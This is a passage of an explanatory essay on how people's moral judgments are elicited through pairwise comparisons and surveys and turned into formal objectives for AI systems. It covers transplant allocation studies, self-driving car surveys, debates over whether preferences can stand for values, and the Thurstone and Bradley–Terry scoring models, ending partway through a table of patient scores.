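# Eliciting moral values for AI: how comparisons and surveys become formal objectives, and what is lost

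## From moral values to a formal objective: the basic terms and steps

Preference elicitation means asking people structured questions to estimate what they prefer. Economists, marketing firms and health services have long used it. Over the past decade, AI researchers have applied the same methods to moral questions, so that a system that allocates donor organs, steers a car or answers questions can follow people's views about what is right. Researchers usually collect many answers to simple questions, most often about which of two options is better. They fit a mathematical function to the answers, then program or train the system to maximize that function. Anything people care about that is missing from the function has no influence on what the system does.

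### One kidney and two patients

A hospital has one donor kidney and two patients who could use it. Patient A would gain 20 years of life from the transplant and has no dependents. Patient B would gain 10 years and has two dependents.

The case is invented, but it resembles ones researchers have put to volunteers, and the volunteers split on them. Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, showed people twenty pairs in which one patient always had the longer life expectancy and the other always had more dependents. The 65 people in the control group chose the patient expected to live longer 45% of the time on average. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, used a pair closer to this case: 20 years and no dependents against 10 years and one elderly dependent. About 47% of answers favored the first patient, though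 the two patients also differed in waiting time, expected working hours and weight.

Suppose a respondent thinks that B should get the kidney. She cares that people live long lives and that families keep the person they depend on. These are her values, the general things she thinks matter, and they don't refer to A or B. Her moral judgment is that B ought to get the kidney. This can differ from what she would like, for instance if A is her brother. Her preference is her ranking of "kidney to B" above "kidney to A"; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective, comparative evaluation. Her choice is her click on the button marked B, which is the only one of these that researchers observe.

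Computer scientists often write "preference" where a philosopher would write "judgment". In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) use "moral preference" for a person's impartial view of which action is right when that action could seriously harm others. They contrast it with a preference for whatever benefits the chooser. They note that "judgment" would describe the same thing, and that decision theorists usually speak of preferences over outcomes, not actions. Boerstler and colleagues tried to elicit judgments by asking who should receive the kidney, not who the respondent would give it to.

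The word "preference" is also ambiguous. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a judgment that explains choices. In "revealed preference theory", by contrast, preferences merely represent choices or dispositions to choose. The difference matters when a survey requires an answer, because on the majority view a person can click an answer without having a preference, while under revealed preference theory anyone who clicks has one.

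A utility function is a rule that gives each option a number, with higher numbers for more preferred options. Despite the name, it need not be utilitarian. As Keswani and colleagues point out, it can also describe someone who gives patients lower scores for past misbehavior. An objective is the function that an AI system is trained or programmed to maximize. The respondent's utility function describes her preferences, and it becomes an objective only when someone builds it into a system.

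How much the numbers mean depends on the information behind them. Add a patient C, who would gain 5 years and has no dependents, and suppose that the respondent ranks B first, A second and C last. This is ordinal information. The scores 3, 2 and 1 represent it, and so do 100, 2 and 1. Cardinal information also compares the sizes of the gaps, and the classic way to get it is to ask about gambles. Suppose she finds it equally good to give A the kidney for certain or to hold a draw that gives it to B with probability 3/4 and to C with probability 1/4. Set C's utility at 0 and B's at 1. If she values a gamble at the average of its prizes, weighted by their chances, A's utility must be

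3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4.

The zero point and the unit remain arbitrary. Multiplying every score by 4 and adding 1 gives 5, 4 and 1, which represent her equally well. In both versions, A's score is three quarters of the way from C's to B's.

Any system that adds or averages scores relies on cardinal information. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why the order of the options is not enough. An even chance of options scored 2 and 4 averages 3, so it ranks above an even chance of options scored 0 and 5, which averages 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps the four options in the same order but lifts the second average to 5, so the second gamble now ranks higher. In the kidney case, someone who knows only that the respondent ranks B above A cannot work out whether she would rather save one B or two As.

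### Why elicit values at all

Moral decisions cannot always be left to people. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) gives several reasons. When a self-driving car is about to crash, there is no time to consult anyone. The choice of which advertisement to show is too trivial for a person to review, though millions of such choices may matter a great deal. In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors trade donors with one another. The moral question of whom to favor is then part of a search through possible trades that is too hard to do by hand.

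One could also write the rule directly, but ethicists support many different theories, and Freedman and colleagues regard such theories as too vague to program anyway. Organizations do write rules in practice, but Freedman and colleagues describe the weights in working kidney exchanges as often opaque and set ad hoc by a committee. Most people can say that both years of life and dependents count, but it is much harder to give the number a program needs, which is how many years one dependent is worth.

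The remaining argument is about who gets a say, and it would hold even if an expert could write an excellent rule. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) connects moral preference elicitation to the principle that designers should consult the people a system will affect. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) objects that a few decision-makers now make most consequential design choices. Companies have at times agreed in principle. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), for example, opens by stating that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behavior for everyone. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) argues that choices between patients often have no single correct answer, so a faithful system would have to represent people's disagreement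 and indecision as well as the majority view.

Some proponents also hope that a fitted model will correct for human cognitive limitations. This hope is in tension with the other reasons, because someone has to decide which of people's answers are mistakes.

### Uses and origins

Organ allocation has gone further than any other field in putting elicited weights into practice. The United States ranks candidates for donor lungs by a weighted sum of their attributes, and is considering the same scheme for hearts. The weights come from the analytic hierarchy process, a survey method dating from 1977, according to *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026).

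The best-known study of moral judgments about self-driving cars is the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asked people whether a car should harm its passengers or pedestrians. Later researchers trained models on the answers to predict the judgments of individuals and groups. Keswani and colleagues (2025) describe this work and a project that asked the people involved in a food donation service how its algorithm should trade off equity and efficiency.

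Chatbots are the largest application. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model on people's comparisons of responses, and then train the chatbot to score well on it. According to *Decoding Alignment*, OpenAI did this in 2022 by having people rank several responses to the same prompt, then splitting each ranking into all its pairs and dropping the ties. A ranking of four responses without ties yields six comparisons. OpenAI's later collective alignment project also used rankings of four responses, this time from about 1,000 people living in 19 countries. The project compared these rankings with those of a model that applied the company's Model Spec, the document that lays out how its models should behave. People agreed with that model about 80% of the time. Where they disagreed, OpenAI adopted some changes to the document, so people's answers can shape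 written principles as well as a function.

The tools are much older than these uses. In the 1920s, the psychologist L. L. Thurstone's *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* applied techniques for measuring sensations to social values, specifically the seriousness of different crimes. Utility functions come from economics, where people long disagreed about what the numbers meant. Economists first thought of utility as a quantity of pleasure. Vilfredo Pareto argued in 1909 that nobody could measure such quantities accurately and that economists should settle for rankings. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, returned to cardinal numbers, but derived them from preferences among gambles rather than from pleasure. Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preference by choice alone, but economists have largely not adopted that definition, according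 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The methods later gained an official role in health policy. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (2026) describes how US policymakers used the analytic hierarchy process to turn community input into priorities among patients.

### From features to an optimized system

Two transplant studies show the whole process of turning moral values into a formal objective. Freedman and colleagues built a proof of concept for kidney exchange, and six years later Zilberstein and colleagues did the same for heart allocation with newer methods.

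The first step is to choose features, the properties used to describe each option. If the features are years gained and dependents, patient A is described as (20, 0) and patient B as (10, 2). Freedman and colleagues asked 100 people to name attributes that a kidney policy morally ought, and ought not, to take into account. Eighty named age as one that it ought to use, 53 named health-related behavior and 44 named general health. Dependents came fourth with 18 mentions, and the researchers kept only the top three, so their system would have left out B's dependents. Zilberstein and colleagues worked with clinical experts to choose six features of the allocation system as a whole, including the average life years gained per donor heart and the share of waiting patients who survive a year. This step assumes that the list contains everything that matters morally to the decision.

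Researchers next choose the questions to ask. Freedman and colleagues gave each feature two possible values (30 or 70 years old, one drink a month or five a day, no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission), which makes eight patient profiles and 28 possible pairs. The heart study instead showed people two sets of results for the whole system side by side, and a program chose each new pair based on the earlier answers. In either format, researchers assume that a person's judgment of a described option is good evidence of their values and of how they want the system to behave.

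In the kidney study, 289 people recruited online answered all 28 questions and had to pick a patient each time. The 26 people who completed the heart study were recruited through academic communities and could also answer "too close to call". They needed about 40 questions on average, with a range of 17 to 74. Relying on one such session means assuming that people can decide the cases and would decide them the same way on another day.

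Fitting turns the answers into a function. The simplest common form is a linear utility, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the results. For the two kidney patients this gives

u(A) = 20 × w(years) and u(B) = 10 × w(years) + 2 × w(dependents).

B scores higher exactly when one dependent weighs more than five years of life, so if the formula fits a respondent, choosing B shows that she gives one dependent more weight than five years. Questions with other numbers test other ratios. The program in the heart study first chooses questions that cut through the middle of the remaining set of possible weights, then uses a slower search that provably closes in on the right ones if the person answers consistently. On ten further questions per person, the fitted weights predicted 75.8% of answers, or 80% without the "too close to call" replies. Freedman and colleagues instead used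 the Bradley–Terry model, which converts how often options beat one another into a score for each. The linear version of this step assumes that choices come from underlying scores and that considerations add together to produce those scores.

The researchers then combined different people's judgments, a step called aggregation. Freedman and colleagues pooled all 8,092 answers and fitted one set of scores to them. Zilberstein and colleagues fitted weights for each person and averaged them, which put 0.37 of the total weight on life years gained, 0.28 on survival while waiting and 0.04 on the distance a heart travels. Both methods assume that one function can represent many people who disagree.

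The last step is optimization. Freedman and colleagues had never asked whether two patients of one kind outweigh three of another, so they used the scores only to choose among sets of trades that achieved the largest possible number of transplants. In simulations, the exchange matched about 62% of patients whether or not it used the scores. With the scores, it matched patients with the top profile nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one. Replacing the scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order changed very little, so nearly all of the effect came from the order of the scores.

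The heart study relied more heavily on its function, since the policy had to trade all six features against one another. On records from April to December 2019, the new policy achieved 95% of the utility that a planner with perfect foresight could have reached, compared with 66% for the current US policy. Utility here is calculated with the elicited function itself, so these figures measure how well the policy was optimized, not whether the averaged weights of 26 people were the right target. Optimization assumes that the function still tracks what people care about when a computer searches for the highest-scoring options, including options that nobody was asked about.

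## Whether a preference can stand for a moral value

Researchers who build a respondent's answers into a system have to treat her preference for one patient over another as evidence of her values. The argument for doing so is roughly that people's values show in their preferences, which researchers can measure, whereas values are vague. A designer who relies on people's preferences also avoids imposing a contested moral theory on them. On this view, a system that satisfies people's preferences is aligned with their values.

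*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls this family of views "preferentist". It has roots in economics, where economists often use preference satisfaction as a proxy for welfare, as Li (2026) explains in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) names the computer scientist Stuart Russell as one of its supporters.

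### How alignment papers treat values

Few papers that rely on the argument spell it out. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, started from four widely cited papers on learning from human preferences and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They kept the 94 that mention value alignment more than in passing. Two team members read each paper and answered 13 questions about it, such as whether it treats values as revealed preferences or as principles. By their count, 79% of the papers neither define nor describe what they mean by values, 90% treat values as measurable, 82% use preferences as a stand-in for values, and 53% treat values as static.

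Some of these percentages are much more reliable than others. The readers agreed 89% of the time on whether a paper treats values as measurable and 75% of the time on whether it defines them, but only 51% of the time on whether it treats them as static, which is little better than chance. The sample also leans towards preferences, because every paper in it cites work on learning from them, so the 82% can't be generalized to all alignment research.

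Omitting a definition isn't necessarily a mistake. One of the four starting papers, on training GPT-3 to follow instructions, describes its method as matching the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly the project's labelers and researchers, rather than any broader notion of human values. That claim assumes only that researchers can measure preferences. Calling the result "aligned with human values" also requires an argument that those preferences can stand for moral values.

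### Personal and impartial preferences

If people's preferences show their values, it matters which preferences we consider. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), the economist John Harsanyi distinguished a person's ordinary, "subjective" preferences from their "ethical" preferences, the ones they have when judging impartially. Harsanyi proposed that people judge impartially by imagining they have an equal chance of being anyone affected.

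Suppose a self-driving car with one passenger is about to hit ten pedestrians, and can save them only by swerving into a wall, which would kill the passenger. The passenger wants the car to go straight. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the eleven people would want it to swerve, because their chance of dying is 10/11 if the car goes straight and 1/11 if it swerves. The same person can have both preferences without contradiction.

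*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys of Americans about cases in which a self-driving car must either sacrifice its passenger or kill pedestrians. In the first survey, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral to sacrifice the passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. They also rated the most moral way to program such cars, from 0 (always protect the passenger) to 100 (keep casualties as low as possible), and the median answer was 85. A second survey of 451 people varied how many pedestrians the sacrifice would save. When it would save one, 23% approved, and approval rose with the number saved.

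The next two surveys also asked about buying. In one, 259 people imagined riding in the car with someone else, and even those who imagined a family member rated sacrificing the passengers above the midpoint of the morality scale. Their median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them and their relative was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that would protect its passengers even if it killed 10 or 20 pedestrians. In the other, 267 people divided 100 points among several algorithms three times, according to how moral each one was, how comfortable they were with other people's cars using it, and how likely they were to buy a car that used it. The algorithm that would kill its own passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality, 50 for use in other people's cars and 33 for a car they would buy.

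The same respondents considered the same crash each time, but they expressed something close to Harsanyi's ethical preferences when asked "Which is right?" and personal preferences when asked "Which do you want?" A developer could fit an objective to either set of answers and truthfully say that the car follows people's preferences, but the purchase answers would lead to a car that protects its passenger, and the moral answers to one that minimizes deaths.

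A defender of preferences can reply that the developer should just ask the moral question. The surveys don't show that people are confused. Like ordinary free riders, they want everyone else to drive the self-sacrificing car while they drive the protective one. But free riders often welcome a rule that binds everybody, and these respondents did not. In a fifth survey, of 376 people, average support for legally requiring the sacrifice stayed below the midpoint in every scenario, even when an algorithm would save ten lives. In the sixth, of 393 people, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a regulation and 21 with it. So whether the law should require the sacrifice is a separate question, and it bears directly on what to build. Bonnefon and colleagues point out that if regulation put buyers off, the delay in adopting safer cars might lead to more deaths than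 the rule would prevent.

These were stated intentions about cars that nobody could yet buy, and Bonnefon and colleagues warned that opinion might shift. People also don't always act more selfishly than their moral judgments would suggest. *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (2017) reports an experiment in which participants drove a virtual car and could spare people on the road by driving off a cliff. About half consistently did so to save a single virtual person, a far higher share than the 23% who approved of a car killing its passenger to save one pedestrian. Participants were in no real danger, but the comparison gives little reason to treat behavior as the true preference and dismiss the moral answer.

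### Commitments and rankings of rankings

Keeping two rankings for each person, one personal and one impartial, doesn't settle which of them a system should follow. According to the essay *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), the economist Amartya Sen regarded Harsanyi's two rankings as an advance, but saw that they give a person no basis for choosing between them when they conflict.

In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen complains more broadly that economists give each person a single preference ranking and use it to reflect the person's interests, represent their welfare, sum up their idea of what should be done, and describe what they actually choose. He writes that someone who has no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool".

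The preference a choice reveals may not match the chooser's welfare, because people act from different motives. Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, identify three in Sen's argument: self-interest, sympathy and commitment. Sympathy means that other people's welfare affects one's own. A buyer acts from sympathy if she chooses a car that would sacrifice her to save pedestrians because she could not bear to see it kill them, and she may well be happier with her choice. Commitment means doing what one thinks right even though one expects to be worse off. A buyer acts from commitment if she chooses the same car because she thinks it wrong to own one that puts her first, though she would feel safer and happier in it. The two buyers' sales records are identical, but satisfying the second buyer's revealed preference does not raise her welfare, so preference satisfaction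 fails as a proxy for welfare in her case.

Sen proposed to represent moral judgments as rankings of rankings. For example, a driver could rank cars by how well they protect their owner, by how few people they kill, or by how few people they kill except when the owner's child is on board. She might act on the first ranking but think it would be better to act on the third and best to act on the second. Her purchase reveals only the ranking she acts on.

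Someone who thinks preferences can stand for moral values can accept all of this and also ask people which of their preferences they want a system to follow. The answer is still a preference, and a survey that asks who should get the kidney already does something similar. Preferences can therefore reveal values if researchers ask for the right ones, but they cannot determine from preference data alone which ones are right. Someone has to make the moral judgment that a person's answer to a moral question should override what they buy.

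### Measuring what people prefer

Gabriel (2020) acknowledges in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that preferences revealed in behavior have practical advantages. A system has access to the data and can respond in real time, and the approach can draw on a long tradition in welfare economics. But many different utility functions fit the same behavior. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a person who buys ten apples and then two oranges. The shopper may like apples better, but the purchases fit equally well with a function that gives a score of 1 to exactly this sequence and 0 to everything else, or with the theory that the shopper is perversely trying to buy what they like least. Behavior also provides little evidence about situations that people rarely meet, such as emergencies, which may be the ones that matter most morally.

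Surveys solve part of the problem, since a researcher can describe an emergency the respondent has never faced. But what people say can differ from what they do. Li gives several reasons for this, including that circumstances can prevent people from acting on a value and that they may be trading it off against another one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modeling people as making good use of limited time and mental effort. On that assumption, odd behavior is more likely to come from a shortcut than from a strange goal, and decisions people have thought about for longer are better evidence.

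They also accept that a single score can work well in narrow settings. People buying groceries or planning a trip usually know how to weigh cost against quality or time against comfort. A single score is much less likely to work well for choosing between two patients, because some people may find the patients incomparable, and a utility function cannot represent that.

### Whether following preferences is neutral

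Preferences appeal most where people disagree about morality. Harsanyi's approach rests on what *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* calls ethical individualism, the view that moral evaluation depends only on how individuals evaluate things, not on the separate interests of a state or impersonal cultural values. Gabriel similarly worries that even a designer who had found the true moral theory could not expect to persuade everyone of it, and that building it into powerful AI anyway could become a form of domination.

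Gabriel gives three reasons not to take preferences at face value. People want things that harm them, because of addiction, ignorance or shortsightedness. They also have preferences about how others should live, including others' sexuality, and sometimes they want others to suffer. And preferences adapt to circumstances, so people who have had few opportunities may come to want little. A system that satisfied the preferences of a deprived group and a privileged one equally well could leave the deprivation in place. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that, for reasons like these, revealed preferences are not enough. De Vita, in *Individual preferences and social justice*, draws the stronger conclusion that comparisons of how well people's lives are going need a foundation other than preferences.

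The usual defense is to correct the preferences first, so that a system follows what people would want if they were rational and well informed. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) lists several versions. Welfare economists leave out choices made under conditions such as addiction, and others propose "laundered" preferences, with biases removed, or preferences about preferences. The paper objects that every version relies on moral concepts from outside the theory of preference, since someone has to say what counts as an addiction or a bias. Gabriel also notes, following David Hume, that a person can be fully informed and consistent and still want to hurt people.

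This objection shows that preferences are not neutral, but a designer who relies on them can still impose less of their own moral view on others. Ignoring choices made under addiction, for example, relies on a moral view that most people already share, so it imposes much less than programming a car to be utilitarian. Adaptive preferences are harder to deal with. To correct them, the designer has to estimate what a person would have hoped for in a better life, and the person's actual preferences are poor evidence of that.

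### Principles, norms and roles as alternative targets

Satisfying preferences is only one thing that "alignment" could mean. Gabriel distinguishes six targets, which lead to different behavior when, for example, a smoker who has been trying to quit tells an AI assistant to order cigarettes. An assistant that follows instructions literally orders them, even at an absurd price. One that follows the smoker's intentions orders the usual brand at the usual price. One that follows revealed preferences might reorder every week unprompted, based on the smoker's history. One that follows informed preferences works out what the smoker would want with full information and clear thinking, and one that serves the smoker's interests probably orders nothing. An assistant aligned with values does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it, and might apply a principle such as John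 Stuart Mill's, that people may do as they wish unless they harm someone else.

Gabriel favors principles because they can combine the other targets and cover justice, rights and the welfare of animals. He sees the task as finding principles that people with different moralities could accept as fair. One could look for principles that most moral traditions already support, such as human rights, or ask what people would choose if they did not know their own position or beliefs. One could also let people vote and deliberate, which again relies on preferences, but on preferences about principles.

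Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise a different problem, that preferences contain too little information. A preference records which option someone favors but not why. Two respondents may both give the kidney to A rather than B, one because A would gain more years and the other because B drinks. Their answers match, but they may disagree about a new patient who drinks and would gain many years. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that researchers need to model the values and reasons from which people construct their preferences in order to predict what people would endorse in new cases.

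They also argue that developers misdescribe their own data. People who compare chatbot responses are usually answering a question such as which response follows the instructions better. Their answers judge how good a response is of its kind, which needn't match what they would want for themselves or think best overall. Confusing these judgments with preferences can mislead developers. If most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories, adding up their answers may fairly measure enjoyment, but it does not show that the chatbot ought to write them.

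Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to follow standards suited to their roles and negotiated by the people affected. A self-driving car, for example, should obey the rules of the road. A good assistant is uncertain about what its user wants, does not pretend to know the answer when a choice is hard, lets the user's values change without manipulating them, and refuses to help harm others.

One answer from defenders of preferences is that developers still have to learn what a good assistant does, and that a practical way to learn this is to collect people's judgments of assistants, often as comparisons. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues largely agree. They reject preferences as the target of alignment but accept them as evidence about values and norms, so the two sides disagree here more about how to interpret the data than about whether to collect it.

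Defenders can also define preference more broadly. On this view, a person who thinks an assistant should refuse to help with a crime prefers, all things considered, that it refuse. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that this doesn't help when preferences change. People who take up a new way of life may come to want different things without being better informed, and the goal of satisfying their preferences doesn't settle whether the old or new ones count. A system that aimed at whatever they currently want might even shift their preferences in undesirable ways.

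Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept, however, that many existing norms are oppressive, so a system cannot simply adopt the ones it finds. Shared values also do little to determine which norm is right. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that a utilitarian and a Kantian can both care deeply about harm, though the first adds up harms across everyone and the second forbids using a person merely as a means, whatever the total harm.

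Negotiation may also fail. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that a system could then follow norms people would agree to, and that people will find it easier to agree on principles than on one scale for ranking every outcome. But a designer who works out what people would agree to is guessing at views they have not expressed, much like one who works out their informed preferences. People who agree on a principle may also not want it made law. The people in the first car survey gave minimizing casualties a median rating of 85 out of 100 as the most moral way to program cars, yet when the same researchers asked others about legally requiring such sacrifices, average support was below the midpoint.

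## Pairwise comparisons and how they become scores

When a respondent gives the kidney to B, researchers learn only that she ranks B above A. To get numbers, they collect many such answers and look at the size of the majority for each pair. If 95% of people would choose A over a third patient, C, but only 55% would choose A over B, researchers naturally infer that the gap between A and C is larger than the gap between A and B. Almost every method of turning comparisons into scores relies on this inference. The inference depends on an assumption about why people's answers vary, and that assumption determines what the scores mean.

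### Thurstone's scale of crimes

Thurstone applied the inference to the seriousness of crimes in 1927. At the University of Chicago, 266 students compared 19 offenses in all 171 possible pairs and underlined the more serious offense in each. If the two seemed equal, they had to guess. For example, 75.4% judged forgery worse than bootlegging. Thurstone was measuring only how serious the students thought the offenses were, and accepted that they might be quite wrong by some other standard.

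The theory came from experiments on sensation. Someone who compares the same two weights many times does not always give the same answer. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, explained this by supposing that a person's impression of an object fluctuates around a most common value. On each occasion, the person compares the two impressions of the moment, so the object that usually seems heavier sometimes loses. If the fluctuations are independent and follow normal distributions with standard deviations σ_A and σ_B, then

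P(A over B) = Φ((s_A − s_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where s_A and s_B are the typical impressions and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Working backward from the observed percentages gives the distances between the offenses.

On the finished scale, seduction scored 2.273 and forgery 1.562, with standard deviations of 0.438 and 0.613. The gap of 0.711, divided by the combined standard deviation of 0.753, is 0.94, so the model predicts that 83% of students would judge seduction worse, and 82% did. Other predictions were off by six or seven percentage points, and a few by eight or nine. In one case the scale reversed the majority's judgment. 56% of the students judged homicide worse than rape, but the scale ranked rape higher because of how the two compared with the other offenses. Thurstone thought this might be due to unreliable data.

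A more basic difficulty is that the theory describes one person judging each pair many times, but the data came from 266 people judging each pair once. Thurstone called this a weak point and assumed that opinions in a group spread around an average much as one person's impressions do. *A Law of Comparative Judgment* treats this assumption as safe if the group "is not split in some curious way" by prejudices for or against particular elements. Groups often split on moral questions, for instance over whether a patient's drinking should count at all.

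### The Bradley–Terry model and Luce's axiom

AI researchers more often use the Bradley–Terry model, which replaces Thurstone's normal curve with a simpler one:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

If A and B have equal scores, A has a 50% chance of being chosen. Each point added to A's lead over B multiplies the odds of choosing A by e, about 2.7. An equivalent version gives each option a positive "worth", equal to e raised to the power of its score. The chance of choosing A is then A's worth divided by the sum of the two worths.

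*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the formula to Ernst Zermelo, who used it for chess in 1928. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952, and the Elo ratings that chess players still use are closely related. In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley names food technology, marketing research and sports as the most notable applications.

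The model requires odds to multiply. If people favor A over B by 2 to 1, and B over C by 3 to 1, they must favor A over C by 6 to 1. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce gave a deeper justification in 1959 with what is now known as Luce's choice axiom. It states that the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is available. Formally, if P_T(A) is the chance of choosing A from a set T, then the chance of choosing A from a smaller set S is

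P_S(A) = P_T(A) / (the sum of P_T(k) over every option k in S).

Suppose people choose one patient 50% of the time, a second 30% and a third 20%, and the third is then removed from the options. Under the axiom, people choose the other two 50/80 and 30/80 of the time, or 62.5% and 37.5%. Hamilton and colleagues show that choices satisfy the axiom exactly when every option has a fixed worth and people choose in proportion to it. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

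Luce defended the axiom for simple decisions. In complex ones, where people first choose a category and then an option within it, Luce expected the result to depend on the categories. Moral choices may well work like this. Suppose 55% of people choose patient A over patient B, and the other 45% choose B because B has dependents, which they consider decisive. If we add a patient identical to A, that 45% should still choose B. Under the axiom, however, A and the new patient each keep 55-to-45 odds against B, so B's share falls to 45/155, or 29%. Researchers cannot detect this problem if they ask people only about pairs.

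The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models are closely related. *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017) explains that Thurstone's theory yields Luce's choice probabilities if the noise follows a double-exponential distribution instead of a normal one. Hamilton and colleagues report that the two fitted models are usually very similar in practice, but the 2017 paper finds that the type of noise can significantly affect how well the scores can be estimated.

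### Fitting scores to answers

The scores can depend on features. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Bradley Terry model*, A. Springall formulated a version in which the logarithm of an option's worth, which is its score, is a weighted sum of its properties. Take the two kidney patients, with a weight of 0.08 for each year gained and 0.3 for each dependent:

s_A = 20 × 0.08 + 0 × 0.3 = 1.6

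s_B = 10 × 0.08 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.4

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−0.2) ≈ 0.55.

With these weights, a dependent counts for as much as 3.75 years of life. A dependent would have to count for five years for B to tie with A, so A scores slightly higher and people choose A about 55% of the time.

In practice researchers know the answers and have to find the weights. For any candidate weights, they can calculate how probable each person's answer was and multiply these probabilities together. The product is called the likelihood:

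L = the product, over all answers, of 1 / (1 + e^−(s_chosen − s_rejected)).

The researchers then search for the weights that maximize the likelihood L. If 55 of 100 people choose A, L is highest when the gap between the scores is ln(55/45), or about 0.2. Many pairs of weights produce that gap, including 0.02 per year and zero for dependents, so they also need answers about patients with other combinations of years and dependents.

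When there are more comparisons than adjustable scores, the fitted scores only approximate the results. Freedman and colleagues illustrate this with three imaginary patients and 100 people judging each pair. Patient a beats b 63 times and c 72 times, and b beats c 58 times. Since only relative worth matters, a's worth can be fixed at 1, which leaves two numbers to match three percentages. The fitted worths are 1, 0.57 and 0.40, which imply 64%, 71% and 59%.

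If all 100 people choose A over B, the likelihood has no peak, because a wider gap between the two scores always makes the answers more probable. Hamilton and colleagues' condition for finite scores is that, however the options are divided into two groups, each group contains an option that has beaten at least one option in the other. A respondent who always follows one ranking of eight patients fails this condition. Her answers give the complete order but not the distances between scores, because in this model the distances come entirely from inconsistency and disagreement.

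### What the scores mean

The scores have no natural zero. Adding 100 to both patients' scores leaves the predicted choice between them unchanged, so whether a score is positive, zero or negative does not show whether the option is good, worthless or bad. Thurstone set the zero at vagrancy simply because the students judged it the least serious offense.

The scale of the scores comes from how consistently people choose. Suppose another group also treats a dependent as worth 3.75 years, but fitting its answers gives weights of 0.8 and 3 instead of 0.08 and 0.3. The patients now score 16 and 14, and this group chooses A 88% of the time. Since both groups make the same trade-off, the larger scores may reflect only that the second group read the questions more carefully.

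Pooling people's answers makes the scores even harder to interpret. A 55–45 split might come from 100 people who all find the choice very close, or from 55 who are certain that A should get the kidney and 45 who are certain that B should. The fitted gap between the scores is 0.2 in both cases, even though everyone in the second group may think the difference between A and B is enormous.

Even within one person, equal percentages can correspond to unequal distances if some impressions fluctuate more than others. *Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives an example with three specimens, ranked by quality, in which perceived quality varies one and a half times as much with each step up. If the standard deviations are 2, 3 and 4.5, and the typical impressions lie 2 points apart for the lower pair and 3 for the upper pair, the person will prefer the better specimen 71% of the time in both pairs.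 A Bradley–Terry model, which assumes the same noise throughout, would make the two gaps equal.

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, warn against treating the model's scores as measures of value to society. If people prefer a young patient to an otherwise identical old one with probability 0.9, the model gives the young patient nine times the worth, but this doesn't make that patient nine times as valuable to society. Nearly everyone might choose a patient who would gain 21 years over an identical one who would gain 20, yet few of them would think the difference large. The percentage reflects how reliably people choose the same way, whether or not they are right. *Three Psychophysical Laws* makes this point about Thurstone's law, whose proportions count similar judgments rather than correct ones.

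### Eight patients and twenty-eight pairs

Noothigattu and colleagues directed their warning at Freedman and colleagues' kidney study. They thought its main limitation was that it used choice probabilities to represent social benefit. Freedman and colleagues shared some of these doubts and designed their system to rely on the scores as little as possible.

Freedman and colleagues recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. One survey asked 100 people which attributes a kidney policy ought to consider. The instructions mentioned age as an example, which probably led more people to list it. The survey also measured which attributes came to mind, and these may differ from the ones people would accept. Nine people listed criminal record, but Freedman and colleagues suggest that as many as 30 might have agreed that it should count if asked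 directly.

Next, 289 people compared the eight patients. Half of them saw each pair in reverse order, to cancel any tendency to favor the patient shown at the top. The table gives each patient's share of comparisons won, the fitted worths scaled so that the highest is 1, and a set of evenly spaced weights that the researchers later tried instead.

| Patient | Comparisons won | Fitted worth | Evenly spaced weight |
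|---|---|---|---|
| 30, rarely drinks, otherwise healthy | 94% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 30, rarely drinks, skin cancer in remission | 77% | 0.236 | 0.999 |
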